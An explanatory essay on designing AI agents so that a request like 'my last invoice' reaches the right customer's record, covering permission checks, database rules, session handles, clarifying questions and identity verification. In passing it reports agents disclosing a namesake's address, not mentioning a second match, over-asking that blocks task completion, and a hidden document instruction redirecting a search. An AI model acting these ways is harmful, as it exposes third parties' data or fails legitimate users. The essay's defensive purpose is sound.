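An agent may find support for a wrong guess by searching for it, a danger Beránek calls apparent verification. Suppose a clean-up agent suspects that C-17 and C-42 are one person. It searches for every Maria Lopez with that postcode, finds both accounts, and takes the matching details as confirmation. But it found the accounts by searching for those details, so they were bound to match.

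Under the guardrail, the agent may use any evidence to form a guess, but only some evidence can authorize a merge. For each kind of change, the company decides in advance what must be true. To merge two customer records, the system would need evidence that they belong to the same person, and a shared name and postcode wouldn't count. A matching identity document might, once the company had confirmed it for this purpose. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the system delays the merge. Just before merging, it also checks that neither the records nor the rules have since changed.

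Beránek presents this guardrail as a concept, and nobody has built or tested it. It also depends on the company choosing good rules and confirming evidence correctly, so a false confirmation would still merge the two Marias. But it puts a permission check in a sensible place, because wrongly merging two accounts can cause many mistakes, while wrongly resolving "my last invoice" causes one.

### Who needs which check?

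The right combination depends on who is asking, because the requester's permissions sometimes identify the right customer and sometimes don't.

| Requester | What should limit the search | What needs a separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The customer number from the login | Every request that names a record directly |
| Support employee | The customer number on the ticket | The employee's own permissions |
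| Accountant | The client whose books are open | Whether that client still gives access |
| Member of a shared channel | The sender's customer number | Whether everyone who will see the answer may see it |

For an ordinary customer who only wants to look at an invoice, the limited search is enough if it is the only way to reach one. Companies usually add other ways later, so the company should also check ownership whenever a tool opens a record. Tying permission to the exact request adds little here, since the worst remaining error is that Maria sees her own older invoice. It is worth doing when she asks the agent to pay, because paying the wrong invoice could leave INV-2055 overdue.

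A support employee is allowed to open both Marias' accounts, so the limit has to come from the task. If the ticket names C-17, the application can restrict the search to C-17 and refuse anything else while that ticket is open. The employee's permissions still matter, because a ticket about C-17 shouldn't give a trainee access to an invoice that only the disputes team may read.

The number on the ticket has to be right. If the employee typed "Maria Lopez" when opening the ticket and clicked on the wrong account, the application would still limit the search to C-42. The number should therefore come from a check the caller has passed, such as entering a code sent to the phone on the account.

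Accountants usually have no ticket, but they tend to work on one client at a time. The application can take the customer number from the books the accountant has open and check it against the list of clients who have given access. This would also prevent the mix-up after C-42 withdrew her permission, because an accountant who opened C-42's books and asked for the last invoice would get a refusal instead of C-17's invoice. Some tasks, such as listing every overdue invoice, cover many clients, and for those the right limit is the whole client list. Limiting every request to one client would only push accountants towards a workaround.

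In a shared channel, the application has to pass on who sent the message, and the permission check has to cover the sender and everyone else who will read the answer. Resolving "my last invoice" can't check the other readers' permissions, because the phrase identifies only the record and its owner.

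## How can a wrong match be kept within the user's own records?

A developer can build the tools so that any invoice the agent picks by mistake is one of Maria's own, though no design guarantees that the agent will pick INV-2055 every time she asks for "my last invoice". The pseudocode below has one tool that finds an invoice and one that pays it. The model fills in only the values in parentheses.

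```
find_invoice(record_type, date_rule, statuses):
    in one database transaction:
        set app.customer_id = login.customer_id
        rows = SELECT id, issue_date, due_date, total
               FROM invoices
               WHERE customer_id = login.customer_id
                 AND type = record_type
                 AND status IN statuses
               ORDER BY date_rule DESC NULLS LAST
               LIMIT 2
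    add new_handle(session, id) to each row
    return rows

pay_invoice(handle):
    invoice_id = handles[session][handle]
    in one database transaction:
        set app.customer_id = login.customer_id
        invoice = SELECT * FROM invoices
                  WHERE id = invoice_id FOR UPDATE
        stop if there is no such row or it is not open
        pay the invoice
```

The design has five parts, and each leaves an error for another part to stop.

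| Part | An error it stops | An error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number from the login | The model searches for any Maria Lopez | A developer leaves the number out of a query |
| Fixed choices for the model | The model drops the owner filter after an empty search | The model sorts by due date and gets INV-2041 |
| Owner condition in the database | A query without an owner line returns INV-2060 | The agent sends INV-2060 to a payment service outside the database |
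| Handle for this session | The model passes on an invented or copied invoice number | The model confuses the handles for INV-2055 and INV-2041 |
| Second check when the action runs | C-17 pays an invoice that has since moved to C-42 | C-17 pays INV-2041 |

With all five in place, Maria may still get INV-2041 instead of INV-2055, but she won't get INV-2060 as long as the company has recorded the right owner for each invoice.

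### The customer number comes from the login

The search tool has no input field for a customer. The application reads C-17 from the login and passes it directly to the tool's code, so the model can't search under C-42 even if a document contains a hidden instruction to do so. This requires a login. The simulated shop in the earlier tests had no login, so the researchers had the server check the street instead.

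*The org-scoped getInvoiceStats tool*, a lesson from a programming course, builds a similar tool for invoice statistics. The model may choose a status and a start date, and the tool rejects any other field. The lesson also includes a switch that makes the tool accept an organization's ID from the model, so students can see the leak this causes.

Common agent frameworks can pass a user's identity to a tool in this way. In LangChain, a developer can give a tool a `runtime` parameter, which the framework fills in when the tool runs and leaves out of the description the model receives. The parameter can hold a user ID that stays fixed for the whole run. LangChain's older guide, *How to pass run time values to a tool*, warned that letting the model control the user ID may be a security risk.

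OpenAI's *Context Management* describes an object that the application passes to each run but does not send to the model. In the sample code, a user asks "What is the age of the user?" and the model calls a tool with no input fields, because the tool's code gets the user's name from that object.

Google documents two approaches. In *AuthServices*, a tool can have a parameter for the user, but the server replaces its value with a field from the login token. A sample in *Safety and Security for AI Agents* lets the model fill in a user ID and compares it with the session's before the tool runs. This check would also block C-42's number, but it works only for tools that take a user ID, and a call such as `get_invoice(id="INV-2060")` doesn't include one.

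Official sample code isn't always safe to copy into an agent for customers. AI SDK's *Runtime and Tool Context* recommends keeping tenant and session data out of the prompt, but in its customer-lookup example, the model supplies the `customerId`. The logged-in user's ID is in shared data that the framework doesn't pass directly to the tool's code. This design could suit an employee who looks up many customers, but if customer C-17 used the tool, it could return C-42's details.

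These features pass an identity to the tool but don't check that it is the right one. IBM's *Context variables* lists several sources for such values, including a signed login token and the web page that hosts the chat. A customer can change what a page in their own browser sends, so the customer number should come from the signed token.

The user's identity can also get lost or changed between tools. Workato's *MCP verified user access* warns that if one automated workflow calls another, actions in the second that should run as the user revert to the service account. In OpenAI's framework, nested agents share one context object by default, so if an agent handles two customers in the same run and changes the customer number for one, a nested agent working for the other could read the wrong number.

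### A few choices for the model

The model still has to interpret the request. For "my last invoice" it should choose the record type `invoice`, the date rule `issue_date`, and the statuses `open` and `paid`. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list, so if Maria asks for her last unpaid invoice and the model enters `unpaid` as the status, the framework rejects the call and the model can try again with `open`.

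A model that writes its own database queries could drop the customer filter after a search returns nothing. If the model can only choose from fixed search options, it can change the date rule or the status but cannot widen the search to other customers.

The tool returns up to two rows so the agent can detect a tie, such as two invoices issued on the same day. Each row contains only the invoice number, dates, total and handle. The course's invoice tool is stricter and returns only totals and counts, partly because the model reprocesses earlier results at every step, which adds to the cost. Leaving out addresses and purchases also limits what the agent could disclose if another part of the design failed.

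### The owner condition in the database

The query in `find_invoice` includes the customer number, but the next developer may forget it. Row-level security is a database feature that adds the condition to every ordinary query on a table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how to write such a rule, which for the invoice table could be:

```
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id'));
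```

PostgreSQL tests each row against this rule before it applies the query's own conditions, except that functions that can't leak data may run first. The query without an owner line therefore returns INV-2055 to C-17. The rule also covers a PDF tool added later, if that tool reads the same table. If a developer turns on row-level security but writes no rule, the table appears empty, so the mistake exposes no records.

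These rules don't apply to database superusers, accounts with a special bypass attribute or, by default, the table's owner. An agent that connects with the login that created the tables would get INV-2060 as if the rule didn't exist. The developer should give the agent an ordinary login and test the rule with that login instead of an administrator's.

PostgreSQL's examples identify people by their database login, but many applications share one login among all customers. The pseudocode therefore sets the customer number at the start of each transaction, and the number has to expire when the transaction ends. Otherwise, the next request to reuse the connection could run as the previous customer, a problem similar to the leftover replies in ChatGPT's cache.

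This arrangement isn't safe if the model can write its own SQL, because the model could also change the customer number. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes putting the restriction in a database view instead. In its example, a customer asks a luggage service "Where is my bag?", and the view of the luggage table includes the condition `customer_id = $@app_end_userid`. The application supplies the ID separately from the query, so even if the model writes a query that is much too broad, it gets only that customer's bags. Oracle has a similar feature, in which the same SQL returns different rows depending on who has signed in.

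### A handle that works only in this session

The search tool adds a handle, such as `k7f2`, to each invoice it returns. The server keeps a private list for Maria's session that maps `k7f2` to INV-2055. The agent can tell Maria the invoice number, but the payment tool accepts only the handle.

This matters most when the payment goes through another company's service, which the billing database's rules don't cover. If the model invents INV-2056 or copies INV-2060 from an email, the payment tool finds no such handle and stops before contacting that service. A handle also works only in its own session, so it can't open anything if it ends up in another customer's chat or an agent's long-term memory.

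Customers will still type invoice numbers from old emails. The search tool could accept a number as an optional filter, look for it among the customer's own invoices, and return a handle if it finds a match.

Handles don't help the model interpret the request. If the search returns both of Maria's invoices, each has a valid handle, and the model can still choose the one for INV-2041 by mistake.

### A second check when the action runs

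Maria might look at INV-2055 at 10:00 and ask the agent to pay it at 10:20. If a clerk finds in between that the company billed the wrong Maria and moves the invoice to C-42, the handle still points to INV-2055. The payment tool therefore reads the row again under C-17, finds nothing and stops. In the pseudocode, `FOR UPDATE` locks the invoice so nobody can change it between this check and the payment.

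Avo's *Agents and tools*, the documentation for an assistant in business administration software, describes a similar sequence. For some actions, the software checks the user's permission when the model proposes the action and again when the user confirms it. Ahmed also recommends enforcing permissions when the query runs, even if the agent has already used them to choose the record.

The gap between request and action can be much longer than twenty minutes. *Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, published by Oso, which sells authorization software, gives the example of Melody, who asks a chatbot to archive expense reports on the 15th of every month. She may have permission to archive them only during her shift, but the job could run after it ends.

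If Maria asks the agent to pay her last invoice every month, the application should save her customer number and the date rule, then search and check permission again each time. It shouldn't save a handle, because her last invoice will be different next month.

### What the added checks changed in a test

Ahmed's August 2026 experiment tested a similar set of checks on an operations data source and a compliance data source, using 21 questions from users in four roles. One agent turned each question into a query and ran it. A second agent also checked permissions, limited the possible records to those the user could see, and tested whether the data could answer the question, and it could decline to answer.

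| Result | Without the added checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 43% | 95% |
| Policy violations | 7 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Correct refusals | 0% | 100% |

The percentages for correct outcomes correspond to 9 and 20 of the 21 questions. The improvement came from questions an agent should decline, since the two agents were equally accurate on those that both answered. The first agent could not refuse, so it failed every question that called for a refusal.

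This is good evidence that the checks can work as Ahmed designed them to, but weak evidence about agents in use. The test was small and all its data was synthetic. Both agents also received the same already parsed request, so neither had to work out what the user wanted. The test couldn't show whether an agent would misread "last" and choose INV-2041.

Both agents reportedly took less than half a millisecond per answer, which is much too fast for a call to a language model, so the experiment seems to have tested only the ordinary code around the model. Ahmed credits most of the benefit to the tests of whether the data could answer a question, but he added all the checks at once and doesn't report results for each one separately.

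### When "my" covers more than one customer

A single customer number is too simple for some accounts. Suppose C-17 is a joint account that Maria shares with her husband. The company needs a list of which people belong to which accounts, and the database rule has to consult it:

```
USING (customer_id IN
       (SELECT customer_id FROM members
        WHERE person_id = current_setting('app.person_id')))
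```

PostgreSQL allows this, but its documentation describes a timing problem. Suppose the couple separates, and a clerk removes the husband from the list and adds Maria's new address to INV-2055 in a single transaction. If his agent calls `pay_invoice` at that moment, its request may wait for the clerk's change to finish, then read the new version of the invoice but check his access against the old list. He could then get her new address. The company can avoid this by removing him first and waiting for all running transactions to end before adding the address.

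Even when the list is correct, Maria and her husband can see each other's invoices. Maria might ask for her last invoice and see one for a birthday present that her husband bought her. If the company wants to keep such purchases private, it has to record which person made each one.

A finance manager at a parent company can usually see invoices from every subsidiary, while a bookkeeper at one subsidiary should see only that subsidiary's. When the finance manager asks for "our last invoice", they could mean any of a dozen companies, so the tool needs a field for the company. The server can use the manager's login to list the companies they may access and give the model a session handle for each one. The model may still choose the wrong subsidiary, but it can't choose a company outside the group.

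The list of subsidiaries also has to stay current. If the parent sells a subsidiary on Monday, the manager may still have an open conversation that includes that subsidiary's invoices. The second check would block a payment on Tuesday, but it can't remove the invoices the agent has already shown.

When an employee acts for a customer, the database can enforce both the employee's permissions and the limit from the ticket. A sample rule in PostgreSQL's documentation lets account managers see only the accounts assigned to them, and a second rule can restrict the search to the customer on the ticket.

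Access rules are easy to get wrong in PostgreSQL because it combines them with "or" by default. If one rule covers an employee's assigned accounts and another covers the customer on the ticket, the employee can open any invoice that meets either rule. The developer has to mark the ticket rule as restrictive so that an invoice must meet both. Oso describes the general aim as limiting an agent to actions that the agent and the user are both allowed to take and that the task requires.

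### Caches and search indexes

Row-level security protects the invoice table, but not copies of its contents. A cache is particularly risky because a simple one might save each result under a key made from the search tool's name and inputs, which no longer include the customer number.

| Time | Requester | Cache key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | C-42 | `invoice, issue_date, open+paid` | The database returns INV-2060, and the cache saves it |
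| 10:00 | C-17 | `invoice, issue_date, open+paid` | The cache returns INV-2060 |

The second request never reaches the database, so its owner rule has no effect. C-17 can't use the handle from C-42's session to pay the invoice, but she has already seen its number, dates and total.

The key must therefore include the customer number from the login. For an employee, it should include both the employee and the customer on the ticket, because two employees may have different permissions for the same customer. Permissions can also change while a result is in the cache. The application can clear the affected results when they do, or not cache invoices, since finding one customer's newest invoice is usually a quick query.

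Search indexes cause a similar problem. To answer a question such as "which invoice was for the lamp?", an agent may search embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that help a computer find passages with similar meanings. As Oso points out, the permissions belong to the original records, so the company has to connect each embedding to the record it came from. If it copies the access list into the index, it has to keep the copy up to date.

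Suppose C-42 withdraws her accountant's access on Monday, but the index doesn't update until midnight. That afternoon the accountant asks about a lamp, and the model receives text from INV-2060 through the index before any check on `get_invoice` runs.

A safer index returns only record identifiers to the application's code. The code then fetches those records from the database under the requester's current permissions, and gives the model only what the database returns. If the records are in another company's system, the code has to check each one against that system, which can slow the search.

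The index should still filter by owner before it ranks results. If it returned the ten best matches from all customers and the database then removed nine that belonged to other customers, the agent might miss a relevant invoice that ranked eleventh.

A fresh permission check won't catch a wrong match caused by an index that is missing new records. If INV-2055 isn't in the index yet, a search for Maria's last invoice returns INV-2041, and the check passes because she is allowed to see it. The agent should use the index to search for descriptions such as "the lamp", and query the invoice table directly when the request depends on which record is newest.

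## When should the agent ask, and what may its question reveal?

With the tools described above, a logged-in Maria can only get her own invoices, but the agent still has to decide whether to pay INV-2055 or first ask whether she means that one. The decision is harder without a login, as in the simulated shop, because the question can expose another customer's data. If the agent asks, "Do you mean the Maria Lopez on Elm Street?", it reveals where that customer lives.

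### What the agent must settle first

A request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. Linguists call this a presupposition. Zhao and colleagues use the idea to define when an agent may act, in a rule they call the look-or-ask standard. An action a is licensed if, for every claim φ that the instruction relies on,

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ, or φ ∈ Dₐ.

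Each of the three conditions is a different way to deal with a claim:

- σ ⊆ φ means that the agent has seen that the claim holds. σ is the set of situations that could have produced what the agent observed, and the claim is true in all of them.
- φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ means that the agent asked the user about the claim as an open question (Q), and the user either decided it in favor of the action or authorized the action anyway (V).
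- φ ∈ Dₐ means that the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay her last invoice. The search tool returns her two newest invoices, dated 28 November and 3 November, so the agent can see that only one is the newest. If both had the same date, the agent would have to either ask her which one she meant, or schedule one of them, INV-2055, for payment that night and tell her about the other while she can still cancel.

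No lookup can show whether Maria uses "last" to mean the latest issue date or the latest due date. Zhao and colleagues tested claims about how many records exist, not about what a word means. Still, telling Maria which invoice the agent chose would address this doubt too, if she can still cancel.

Agents don't reliably tell the user about a second match. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool that reversed the action, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted two matches, 11 mentioned the second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

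This option is never available for showing C-17 her namesake's invoice, because nobody can make her unsee it.

### Why no agent can detect a hidden match

tau-bench's lookup returns one customer whether one or two fit the name and postcode. The agent's first step depends only on its instructions and the request, which are the same in both cases. If every lookup then returns the same results, the agent's next step is equally likely to be the same, and so on until it acts or asks. Zhao and colleagues express this as

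α₁(π) = α₂(π),

where π is the agent's policy, including its model, prompt and any added checks. α₁ is the probability that it acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ is the same probability when two match. An agent that acts without asking for 96% of customers who have no namesake will therefore also do so for 96% of those who have one.

In practice the results may differ slightly, for instance because an ID looks odd. The general version of the bound is

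|α₁(π) − α₂(π)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability between the two cases for any set of possible transcripts. If the results give away the second match in only 3% of conversations, the two rates can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

A second result covers added checks, such as an instruction in the prompt or another model that reviews the call. If the lookups return the same results in two cases, a check makes the agent less likely to act by the same amount in both. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs new information from the user or from a different lookup.

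Behind a first-match lookup, then, an agent that follows the standard has to ask every customer, including the great majority who have no namesake.

### A 50-cent question

An older view is that an agent should ask only when the answer is worth the trouble. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the person wanted that help, weighed the benefits and drawbacks, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead.

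Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = V_post(q) − V,

where V is the expected value of the best action now, and V_post(q) is the expected value of the best action after an answer, averaged over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, c. Otherwise it acts.

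Suppose a wrong payment costs $500 and there is a 2% chance the agent has the wrong record. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10. If answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the customer's time and always prevents the error, asking saves $9.50 on average.

The result changes with the probability and the stakes. All these figures are made up.

| Chance of a wrong record | Cost of the error | Expected loss | Worth a 50-cent question? |
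|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 | $10.00 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | Break-even |
| 0.01% | $500 | $0.05 | No |
| 2% | $1 | $0.02 | No |

The two views differ on the third row. Under the look-or-ask standard, the agent must ask however unlikely a collision is. Over a million requests, asking would take $500,000 worth of customers' time and prevent about 100 errors that would cost $50,000 in total. It can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. When Zhao and colleagues added a warning about other matches and a stricter identity policy, the 13 earlier agents completed 587 of 1,131 tasks instead of 747, although no customer in those runs had a namesake. The two newest models nearly stopped completing tasks.

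The calculation also has a weakness, because its result depends on whose losses it counts. Dong and colleagues measure how well the action suits the user and subtract the user's effort. But if C-17 sees INV-2060, much of the harm falls on C-42, who isn't in the conversation. A developer would have to add her loss, which is hard to quantify. The probability is also hard to get. An agent that sees one record can't tell from it how common namesakes are, so the company would have to measure that.

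In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is decent evidence that an agent can adjust its questions to the stakes without manual tuning. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and the researchers set the costs themselves. None of the tasks involved a risk to a third person's data.

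A lookup that reports when two customers match removes most of the disagreement, because the agent then needs to ask only those customers. At a collision rate of 0.02%, that is 200 questions per million requests, or $100 of customers' time. Each question is worthwhile because picking one of two equally likely accounts has an expected loss of $250.

### Fewer questions at Adobe

Companies that build assistants tend to worry more about asking too much than too little. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for an Adobe assistant that answers business users' questions about their data. Several small components first examine the request. One, an entity linker, flags names that could refer to several database entries. A language model then uses the components' reports to decide whether to ask, and writes the question. If a user types "TEST", for example, the assistant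 asks whether they mean the segment or the dataset of that name, and shows a button for each.

The researchers tested the system on 100 real requests that the assistant's existing detector had classified as ambiguous, and people judged which ones needed a question. The comparison system used the existing detector and a prompt with ten examples. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

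| Result | Comparison system | ECLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 82 | 52 |
| Questions that were needed | 60 (73%) | 47 (90%) |
| Needed questions that it didn't ask | 12 | 27 |

The comparison is approximate because the percentages imply slightly different totals of requests that needed a question, 72 and 74. Still, ECLAIR asked far fewer unnecessary questions than the comparison system, which was hardly more precise than one that always asks. But ECLAIR missed more than a third of the requests that needed a question.

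Murzaku and colleagues accept that trade and aim for at least 98% of questions to be necessary. They noticed that some users type keywords as if into a search engine, and guessing what these users want often works better than asking. That is reasonable for an assistant that looks up a dataset, but an agent that pays invoices shouldn't miss a third of ambiguous requests. The test used GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better on both measures.

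Adobe also tried answering first and mentioning the ambiguity afterwards. This would work well for "show me my last invoice" if the agent searches only Maria's invoices. The agent could reply, "Your last invoice is INV-2055, issued on 28 November", and Maria could correct it if she meant another one.

### Questions that disclose data

Once Maria has logged in, the agent can ask whether she means her invoice from 3 November or the one from 28 November without revealing anything about another customer. If the agent is still trying to find out which Maria it is talking to, its question could reveal another customer's information.

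| Method | What the agent receives | What the requester may learn |
|---|---|---|
| List the candidates | Both accounts | Anything the agent repeats from the other account |
| Mask them | Both accounts, with part of each address hidden | Whatever the mask leaves visible |
| Let the server check a detail | No account until the detail matches | That another customer has the same name and postcode |

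A full list suits employees who may see every account on it. In a prototype by engineers at Oracle, a request such as "Find the Smith account" returns a short list with details such as status, location and recent activity. The employee picks an account, and the application checks permission again before opening the record. Showing the same list to a customer would leak other people's data, and agents in the simulated shop often repeated parts of such lists.

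Zhao and colleagues used a mask that always showed the street name and revealed digits of the house number until the two addresses looked different. Agents often read the street name out. A mask that also hid the street name would disclose less, but the researchers didn't test one.

When the server checks the answer, the agent never receives the other address, so it can only ask an open question, such as "What is your street address?" An address can't distinguish two people who share it, such as a father and son with the same name, so the server needs another detail for them.

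Even this method can reveal that another customer exists. In the experiment, the server returned the error "2 users match this name and zip code" to the agent. If the agent repeats that, C-17 learns that someone nearby with the same name uses the same company. Telling the agent not to repeat the error wouldn't fully solve this, because a customer can infer the match if the agent asks for a street only when two accounts match. The company can avoid the problem by asking everyone for their street along with their name and postcode.

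### What "not found" reveals

An error message can confirm that somebody is a customer. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* warns against replies such as "This email address doesn't exist in our database", because anyone could then test a list of addresses and learn which have accounts. It recommends replying in both cases that a reset email will be sent if the address is on file.

A server can reveal whether an account exists even when its error messages are worded identically. It may take longer to reject a wrong password than an unknown user, because it checks a password only for users who exist. It may also return different status codes in the two cases. MITRE also advises against inconsistent messages that could reveal this information.

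An invoice agent should give C-17 the same reply for INV-2060, which belongs to C-42, and INV-9999, which doesn't exist. It could say, "I can't find that invoice in your account." If the tool returns "access denied" for one and "not found" for the other, the model's reply may reveal the difference. The tool should therefore return the same result for both, as a search limited to C-17's invoices does automatically.

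OWASP points out that vague messages may confuse legitimate users and lead them to give up. Telling a customer that her postcode is wrong would help her correct a typo, but it would also help someone trying to work out C-42's address. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity services to prevent people who fail a check from inferring which of their details were correct.

### A correct address doesn't prove identity

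The server check helps an honest C-17 reach her own account, but it doesn't stop someone who knows C-42's street. Neighbors, relatives and anyone who has sent C-42 a parcel know it. C-17 may know it too if the post office has ever mixed up their mail.

NIST's glossary separates two tasks that can use the same question. Identity resolution means collecting enough information to distinguish one person from everyone else the service deals with. Knowledge-based verification means testing whether someone knows personal information to confirm that they are who they claim to be. An agent can reasonably ask for a street to find the right Maria Lopez, but a correct answer doesn't show that she is the person typing.

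NIST's current guidelines say that knowledge-based verification "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", though they allow such questions as an extra signal in fraud management. In explaining why an earlier version of the guidelines withdrew security questions, NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* says that the answers are often "private but not secret". A user's birth date and street both have this weakness.

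Under the guidelines, people can verify their identity by showing that they control something or physically match a document. They can enter a confirmation code, log in to an existing account, report the amount of a tiny deposit made to their bank account, or have their face compared with the photo on an identity document. NIST wrote these rules for services that establish who people are, but the objection to a street or birth date applies just as well to an agent that shows bills.

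The agent's simplest option is to send Maria to the login page. If she can't log in, it can send a code to a phone number or email address already on the account. It must not accept a new address from the person asking. Accepting one was the flaw in Instagram's recovery tool.

### Guesses and unanswerable questions

Someone who doesn't know C-42's address can also guess. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* generally limits consecutive failed login attempts on one account to 100. That limit is sensible for a random six-digit code, which 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, but it is far too high for an address. If a masked list shows "7** Elm Street", an attacker could try all 100 possible house numbers, from 700 to 799.

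A limit of three guesses would reduce the chance to 3%. The server has to keep the count, because an attacker can start a new chat. OWASP recommends counting failures per account instead of per IP address, since attackers can switch between many addresses. But a wrong street matches neither Maria's account, so the server should count failures for each combination of name and postcode. An attacker could then lock both Marias out of the chat by deliberately guessing wrong, which is another reason to keep the login page available.

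Honest customers may fail because they don't have the information the agent asks for. In the shop test, the two newest models often failed because they kept asking for an email address that the simulated customer didn't have. A real customer would usually know her email address, but she might not know an invoice number or which email address she used to open the account five years ago.

In Dong and colleagues' calculation, a question that nobody can answer is worth nothing and still costs 50 cents, so the agent should ask about things people remember. Maria can answer "The one from 28 November or the one from 3 November?" more easily than "INV-2055 or INV-2041?" If she can't answer, the agent can offer another way to identify the record or pass her to an employee. It shouldn't treat "I don't know, just go ahead" as evidence that it has the right account.

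### Approving without reading

People also say yes too easily. In the shop test with a full list, the simulated customer had confirmed the agent's choice before 36 of the 86 changes to the wrong account.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in real users of its coding agent. At the time, the agent asked permission by default before it ran commands or changed files, and after many prompts people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic has since ended that default on several plans, and its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

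That figure alone doesn't show that people aren't reading. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them, and Anthropic itself says that most were probably safe and routine. The useful number would be how often users approve a command that they should have refused.

NIST has seen this problem in logins too, where attackers send a person repeated approval requests until the person approves one to stop the annoyance. NIST therefore no longer accepts a method in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve. The user has to transfer the code from one device to the other, and can't pick it from a short list because they could guess.

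Maria's agent could apply the same idea to payments. If it asks "Pay INV-2041?", she might quickly say yes even if she means INV-2055. Asking her to choose between two dates is better, but a careless tap would still be right half the time. The agent could instead ask her to type the amount she expects to pay before it shows her any invoice, then compare her answer with the amount on the invoice it has chosen. This would catch a wrong choice unless both invoices are for the same amount, as they would be for a monthly subscription.
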